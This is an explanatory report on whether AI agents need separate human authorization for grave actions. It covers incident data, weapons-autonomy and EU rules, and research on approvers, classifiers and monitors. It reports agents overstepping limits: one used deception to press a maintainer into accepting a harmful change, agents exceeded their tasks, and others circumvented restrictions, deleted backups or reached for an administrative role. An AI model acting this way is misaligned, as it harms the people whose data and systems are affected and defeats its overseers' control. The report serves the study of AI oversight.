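The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which an agent used deception to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept a harmful change. The maintainer refused. Unlike in the other cases, the agent could propose a change but not add it, and the person who could add it did not work for the agent's operator or share its goal.

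AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A tired or trusting second person might have accepted the change. The report also describes only one refusal, which gives little evidence of how often maintainers would resist.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. This mode authorization was far broader than its purpose, since it also let them contact strangers. AISI had not told them to avoid doing so, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the agents' behavior, because they sometimes went too far even when they had what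 they needed to succeed.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and finer controls on network access. Internet access was previously the default in these tests, but staff will have to justify it each time.

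### What incident reports cannot show

These incidents became public because Lemkin and Yue posted about their own agents, anonymous employees talked to a newspaper about Kiro, and Anthropic and AISI published their own findings. A company whose agent deletes something replaceable has little reason to tell anyone.

Even an organization that searches its own records can miss cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million in a first scan for closer review, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because it was less severe, but it shows that a count of incidents depends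 heavily on what the searchers are looking for.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security company Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the total number of agent actions and the number of similar cases missing from the collection are both unknown. The 188 cases would give a rate of about 1 in 5,300 if they came from a million actions, but about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

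Developers who monitor their own models can calculate a rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or individual responses. That sounds negligible, but an agent may produce many responses in one task. If each had a 0.01% chance of a circumvention, independently of the others, a task with 1,000 responses would include at least one with probability

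1 − 0.9999^1000 = 0.095, or about 10%.

The true figure could be lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit on what the monitors found, or higher, because monitors miss things.

In AISI's test, by contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is per run, and it cannot be converted to a rate per action without knowing how many actions each run contained. It also comes from a different model, on a hard task, with some safeguards switched off. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

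Gates that work leave even less evidence. When a server refuses a deletion, the only trace may be a line in a log. Suppose two companies each report two incidents in a year (the figures are invented). The first company's gates refused another 500 harmful actions, while the second company's agents attempted only the two that were reported. Their public records look identical, although the first company's gates stopped more than 99% of harmful actions and the second's stopped none.

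## What do current laws and military policies require?

Amazon's peer-review rule, adopted after an outage, is company policy. Governments also have rules on human control of weapons and some civilian AI. Most require that a person be able to supervise or stop the system. Few require permission before each action from someone other than the person or system that chose it.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate" or say when the judgement has to happen. A commander might exercise it by switching on a weapon in one area for an hour and letting the weapon choose every target. The directive does not ban autonomous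 weapons or require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the 2012 version didn't either.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. Setting a weapons control status therefore does not count as selecting a target.

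Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military starts using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before use.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
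|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it, defending bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment only | The weapon | No |
| The same, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | The weapon | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | The weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, twice |

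The reviewers are independent of the weapon and its crew, but they approve a kind of weapon without seeing individual targets. Their approval is a very broad mode authorization. It lapses if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside what they reviewed.

Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles appears to fit the exemption in the table's second row. That exemption exists because such attacks leave little time, but an automatic mode of this kind also fired the missile that hit the F/A-18 in 2003. The directive addresses the confusion in that case by requiring controls to clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform itself. A console built that way would have shown the tactical director that the system would fire once a launcher was made ready.

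Another provision resembles a grant of authority that expires. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. But the weapon enforces this limit itself, so the protection depends on the same system that selects the target.

The directive binds the department's own staff, but it is not a statute. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its three approvals. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into computer networks and may not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs the targeting process as a weapon system in its own right.

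Outsiders cannot easily check compliance. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. This finding is a reason to doubt compliance with internal rules in general, but it doesn't show that any weapon skipped its senior review.

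### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a revised text may differ from the 2023 rules described here. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system with a stop button but no gate would meet the definition.

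Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In March, Kuwaiti forces had mistakenly shot down three American F-15 fighters. Most accounts blamed a Patriot battery, but some anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

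Congress may enact firmer rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and specify what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The military would also have to record failures and near misses, which would supply some of the data missing from public incident reports.

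These requirements are more specific than "appropriate levels", but they give the operator a veto rather than requiring consent to each engagement. They were not yet law on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such rules in the bill.

American allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove lists the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies a person who must approve a given target.

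### Human control of nuclear weapons

American commitments are more definite for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the President's decisions on nuclear use.

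The posture review is policy that a later administration can replace, and the statement with China is a political commitment, not a treaty. The 2025 provision is law, but it states an aim and sets no penalty. All three keep a machine from making the decision, but none requires a second person to agree with the President.

Trump's June memorandum rescinded a 2024 national security memorandum and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from these nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex. The 2025 law remained in place, so the rescission does not prove that nuclear policy changed.

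The Senate draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. So under the draft, software could propose a target, but a person would have to decide whether to launch. This division helps only if that person has time to question the proposal.

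### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. A January order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon's response, which the Arms Control Association calls coercive and unprecedented, included labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

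Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons permanently, and accepted that they might become important for defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

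The Pentagon's assurance was weaker than the contract terms it wanted to remove. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after senior review, so "any lawful use" can include them, and a later official could reverse the department's position. But the Pentagon had a serious objection to letting a supplier control the gate. A company that can disable a weapon during a war might do so by mistake, under pressure or for its own reasons, which would undermine the "always" half of the always/never rule.

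The June memorandum adopts the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This rules out a gate that a vendor controls, but a separate officer could still control one, and nothing in the Pentagon's argument opposes that.

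### The Geneva decision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

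For now, the decision does not require anyone to authorize anything. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the forums where states discuss these weapons have no agreed definition of them, so the experts also lack a common starting point. If the eventual definition covers only weapons that nobody can interrupt, the rules would not apply to a system like Patriot in automatic mode.

### The EU's two-person check

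The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes military uses. Among civilian systems, it places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 14 also calls for overseers to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. But it does not require most high-risk systems to get a person's approval before acting.

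Article 14(5) does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in a crowd by matching their face against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

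In this case the software makes the selection, and two people decide whether it is acted on. The Act's explanatory recitals allow one of them to be the person operating the system, so only the second has to come from outside the operation. The word "separately" matters because paired checkers often miss the same errors.

The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or deportation. Shops and stadiums that use the technology have no such exception.

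Article 5 bans police from using AI to identify people in public in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorize each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. Of the civilian rules here, this one comes closest to a fully separate arming authority, because the body that gives authorization is outside the police and its decision binds them. That body approves each use of the system, but not each match.

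The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply to this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

### Guidance for agents

Most coding agents and office assistants are not in the EU's high-risk group, and the official advice for them is voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends human approval at defined checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, also calls for human approval of high-impact actions. The US standards agency, NIST, started an agent standards initiative in February 2026, but its standards are generally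 voluntary too.

Following this advice would have given someone the chance to refuse several of the deletions described earlier. But the engineer who gave the agent its task could also approve its request, as with Kiro's default setting, so a second person need not be involved.

Companies also write rules for their own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the persistence that Anthropic found in Claude.

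Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code would shape only how the models tend to behave, and an agent with the credentials to delete a backup could still delete it.

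## Should AI agents need separate human authorization for higher-consequence actions?

Official guidance on AI agents mostly recommends human approval before high-impact actions, and companies decide whether to follow it. Some researchers want a person to authorize every serious action. Others think such approvals achieve little and prefer limits enforced in code. A third group would let software check routine actions and have people review only the few serious ones. Hardly anyone would ask for human approval of every action, so the groups disagree mainly about what a person adds when the stakes are high.

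### The case for a person

If an agent can both choose a deletion and carry it out, a single mistake by the agent can lose the data. If someone else must authorize the deletion, the data is lost only when the agent and the approver are both wrong. Separate authorization matters most when nobody can repair the damage.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as people give AI systems more control. They rank AI systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. They oppose only the top level, where they found no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

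Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. The example supports having a person in the decision, but these people had other evidence to check. An approver who sees only the agent's own request is in a position more like that of the Patriot crew that queried the Tornado's broken transponder.

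The paper is less clear about which actions need approval. Ordinary coding agents write and run code, which would put them at the top of the scale, but many do it inside a sandbox, which is a predefined constraint. Someone could accept the whole argument and still let such an agent work all day without asking for approval.

Another argument for requiring human authorization is that somebody must answer for the decision. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues call human confirmation a "responsibility anchor". Their operating system would record who confirmed an action, what the confirmation covered, and which version of the policy applied.

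Like the official guidance, these designs require a person's approval, but not necessarily a second person's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and proposes that the overseer should not be someone who benefits from the approval. That would rule out an engineer waiting for the agent to finish a repair.

### The case against

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made a detailed argument against relying on human overseers. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies ask of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by shifting blame to frontline operators. He later told the Financial Times that overseers work to tight schedules and have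 many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The same thing can happen with weapons. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer whose order to prepare had caused the missile to launch. Signing an approval can make someone usefully accountable if they had the time and information to judge the request and could refuse it without being punished. Otherwise, it may just supply someone to blame. An audit record shows who confirmed an action but not whether that person understood it.

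Green would keep people in the process but have them decide earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. For AI agents, this would be a mode authorization similar to the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, so it could not catch a single bad deletion. But his demand for evidence applies directly to agents, so a company that relies on an approver should know what share of dangerous requests that approver refuses.

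Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree with much of this diagnosis, although two of them also wrote the 2025 paper against full autonomy. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise automated work get less practice at the work and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

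They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, tired approvers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the agent harder to oversee. The loop is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence for lost skills comes from self-reports or other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Their remedies include rotating overseers, planting errors to see who catches them, and having approvers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

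Some security researchers object that neither a model nor a person can guarantee security. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no training can make a model reliably separate commands from data under attack, because the text it receives carries no unforgeable mark of where it came from. They write that "probabilistic compliance is not security" and want fixed rules outside the model to determine which tool calls may run. For example, a spending limit blocks an excessive payment every time, but no one can promise that a human approver will.

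But Bhattarai and Vu say that such boundaries are not enough for overall safety. A rule can check a report's recipient but not whether the report is misleading. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) would leave such judgements to people. In its design, a fixed monitor handles whatever rules can decide, and a person reviews content, particularly when untrusted text may have influenced it. The software also limits how many approval requests that person receives. The evidence for the last two measures comes from a simulated approver.

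Approval also takes time. In *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, says a human in the loop is "just too slow" in many processes for defending against attacks by AI agents. According to the article, a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds, so an approval that takes five minutes would come too late.

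A shortage of time is a good reason to let software disconnect a compromised laptop immediately, since someone can reconnect it later. It is a weaker reason to let software wipe the laptop, because wiping can usually wait. Air defence commanders handle a similar shortage of time by authorizing some responses in advance and keeping the decision on others for themselves.

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Those users chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive. But even a much smaller gain would give companies a reason to avoid approval prompts for routine work.

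### Machines for the routine, people for the rest

Microsoft argued in a consultation by the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In the same consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

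*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) develops this position for agents that manage computing infrastructure. Under its policy, an agent would need no one's approval to restart a program that stores no data, but it would need several people's signatures to change a firewall. It could never delete a database. Each signer would approve a fixed description of the action and the evidence for it, because people are more likely to approve raw tool calls without reading them.

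Anthropic's auto mode also leaves routine approvals to a classifier. In October 2026 the company announced that it would make the mode the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. The classifier can refer some actions to the user, but it is designed never to approve others, such as sending code or passwords outside the organization. To take one of those actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

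Anthropic describes several serious actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one case, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, it was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Because Anthropic chose these examples, they show that the classifier can catch serious actions, but not how reliably it does so.

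The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but by default a production change that the classifier approves can run before anyone looks at it. The reviewer would also be the person running the agent, so an organization that wants a separate authority has to add one, for example by keeping production credentials out of the agent's session until a colleague grants them.

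### Can anyone recognize a grave action beforehand?

Requiring separate human authorization for higher-consequence actions works only if there is a way to identify them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. The software first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them. Any action that neither set of rules covers, such as an unfamiliar one, waits for a person to decide.

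People may disagree about which actions are dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance, and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When another model scored the same actions for risk, it could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones.

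These results probably exaggerate the difficulty. The set was deliberately filled with disguised attacks and borderline cases, such as installing a software package or deploying to a test server, and the reviewers were not human. The reviewers disagreed mostly about the borderline cases. Two engineers could disagree about whether installing a package needs approval and still agree that deleting the customer database does.

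A harder problem is that the same command can be harmless or disastrous, depending on when it is run. For example, one common command discards all uncommitted changes to a program's code, which does no harm if there are none. Claude Code's classifier therefore now receives the state of the code before it judges such a command.

A company can avoid some of these judgements by requiring human approval for actions on a particular resource instead of for a type of command, as Microsoft's Resource Guard does with a backup vault. A person will have to review some harmless requests, but the safeguard doesn't depend on a model's estimate of the danger. The owner of the data, not the agent, should decide which resources are protected.

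### Harm from permitted steps

Even a perfect list of grave actions can miss harm that an agent causes through a series of individually harmless actions. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness in his design, which checks each tool call separately. If the limit is $5,000 per transfer, an agent can move $50,000 in ten transfers, which bank investigators call structuring. He plans to limit the total over a period, like the running total in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway. But an attacker could still spread the transfers over several agents or wait for the period to end.

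Totals do not help prevent information leaks, because copying a single file can be enough to cause one. In Hossain and colleagues' scenario, the agent put private invoice rows into a report for an auditor. Their monitor records where each file came from. If an agent reads three files and writes a fourth, the monitor assigns the fourth the origins of all three, even if the agent copied nothing from them. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the monitor cannot detect which parts of its input the model used.

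In tests, the monitor detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the final request and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. Without its running record of those steps, it detected only 16 of the 80. When some events were missing from its logs, it detected 51. With those events missing, blocking everything the monitor could not assess reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent finished to 76.7%.

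Requiring a person to approve the last step is not an easy remedy. In the researchers' study of human approvers, some violations depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests when they saw a full log, and 7 of 30 when the display stated the consequence. The samples are small, but they give no evidence that a clearer summary was enough for these cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block the violations it can establish and, when evidence is missing, tell a person what is missing and ask them to decide.

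Where possible, an agent should need human authorization for the step that makes the harm real, such as sending the report outside the company, because until then somebody can still delete the file. Some harms have no such step. An agent could weaken a company's security through forty small changes to its settings, none of which would alarm an approver. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects and enforcement while the agent runs as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

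### What a filter and an approver stop

When software chooses which actions a person sees, and the person decides whether they run, the result is a product:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share flagged × share of those the approver rejects.

If the software flags 90% of dangerous actions and an attentive approver rejects half of those, together they stop 45% of dangerous actions (0.9 × 0.5). That is more than a person would stop by reviewing every action but rejecting only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

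Anthropic measured the 13.6% rate in its study of 1,053 testers. The other two figures are assumptions. The 90% is close to the classifier's result in the same study, which used clearly dangerous commands, so the rate would probably be lower for subtle ones. The 50% would require an approver almost four times as good as those testers, and the table shows how much the results depend on the approver.

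| Arrangement | Flagged | Rejected | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter, attentive approver | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Good filter, ordinary approver | 90% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Poor filter, attentive approver | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| No filter, ordinary approver | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| No filter, attentive approver | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the approver is no more careful than before, a filter reduces the share of dangerous actions stopped, because some never reach the approver. A filter helps only if seeing fewer requests makes the approver more careful. To stop more dangerous actions than asking about everything would, an approver behind the 90% filter must reject more than about 15% of the dangerous actions. With the attentive approver, the filter must flag more than about 27% of the dangerous actions.

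Making fewer requests might not be enough on its own, since even Anthropic's fresh testers rejected only about 17%. Describing each request better, as the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study did, would probably help more.

The result can also reverse, making the filter worse than none, if it catches most dangerous actions but misses the worst. Suppose that out of ten dangerous actions, the filter flags nine that would each take an hour to repair and misses one that would take 100 hours. An attentive approver who rejects half of the nine saves 4.5 of the 109 hours, or about 4%. The ordinary approver who sees everything saves 13.6%, or nearly 15 hours on average.

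The software could also block every flagged action without asking anybody, but this would block legitimate work too. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, and the filter flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The software would then block 90 dangerous actions and 495 harmless ones.

For most of the 495, the agent can probably find another way without asking anyone. But the company will need some of these actions, such as removing an old database after moving to a new one, so somebody has to be able to permit them. That approver starts from a refusal and needs a reason to lift it, rather than looking for danger in a stream of requests that are nearly all fine.

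### Too many prompts, or too much permission

Many products combine per-action approval with mode authorization. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 systems ask for approval while the agent works and 16 let users set standing permissions, so at least ten do both. According to the survey, approval requests tire people, and standing permissions tend only to expand. Users click "always allow" when they are busy and seldom go back to remove a permission.

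Asking users to approve each action can lead them to grant much broader authorization than anyone would have at the start. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many have also written a rule that allows any command starting with Python. Python programs can delete files, send data and start other programs, so this rule permits almost everything. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is running.

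Frequent approval requests can also help an attacker. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action among harmless ones. When the software referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it referred 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The exact numbers depend on an assumed rate of reviewer fatigue, but limiting requests is a sensible precaution even if people tire more slowly.

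The survey suggests tools that let users shrink permissions and that warn them when their "always allow" choices have added up to much broader permissions. Permissions that expire by default would need less effort from users. Each approval could also cover more than a single command but less than a whole session. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all of it for review at once. An approver could then see thirty proposed deletions in one list and notice that together they remove every copy from March. This works only if the agent prepares the changes without making them.

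### Narrower credentials, undo and delay

Approval is often unnecessary if the agent cannot take the action at all. SC Media reports that Ben Hanson of the company Zenity endorsed the goal of "least agency" at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The older principle of least privilege limits what a program can access, and least agency would also limit what it can do by itself. An agent that only has to list large files can do its job without permission to delete them.

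When a task includes deletion, someone still has to grant the agent permission to delete, which again raises the question of who that should be. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the same conference called for both task-specific permissions and human oversight of high-risk actions. Narrow credentials reduce the number of actions that need an approver, which gives the approver more time for the rest.

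Making actions reversible can further reduce the number that need authorization. If the storage system keeps deleted files for two weeks, a mistaken deletion is only a nuisance, so an agent can delete files without asking. But the agent must not be able to erase the retained copies. The agent at PocketOS reportedly deleted the backups along with the database. A leaked password or an email to a customer can't be taken back, and a payment may be impossible to recover.

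A delay gives people time to object before an action takes effect. If each day of waiting brings an independent 50% chance that someone notices a bad deletion, a three-day delay catches 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of them on average. If the alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads, the deletion goes ahead however long the delay. A delay is therefore a veto and, like a stop button, fails if nobody uses it, but it gives people days to react where an agent might otherwise finish in seconds. It suits purging old records much better than repairing an outage.

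These measures can simply move the need for authorization to a later step. In the disk example, a deleted backup that stays recoverable on the same disk frees no space. The agent could move the backup to cheaper storage, where the company would pay to keep it. Otherwise someone has to purge it, and the purge would then need separate approval.
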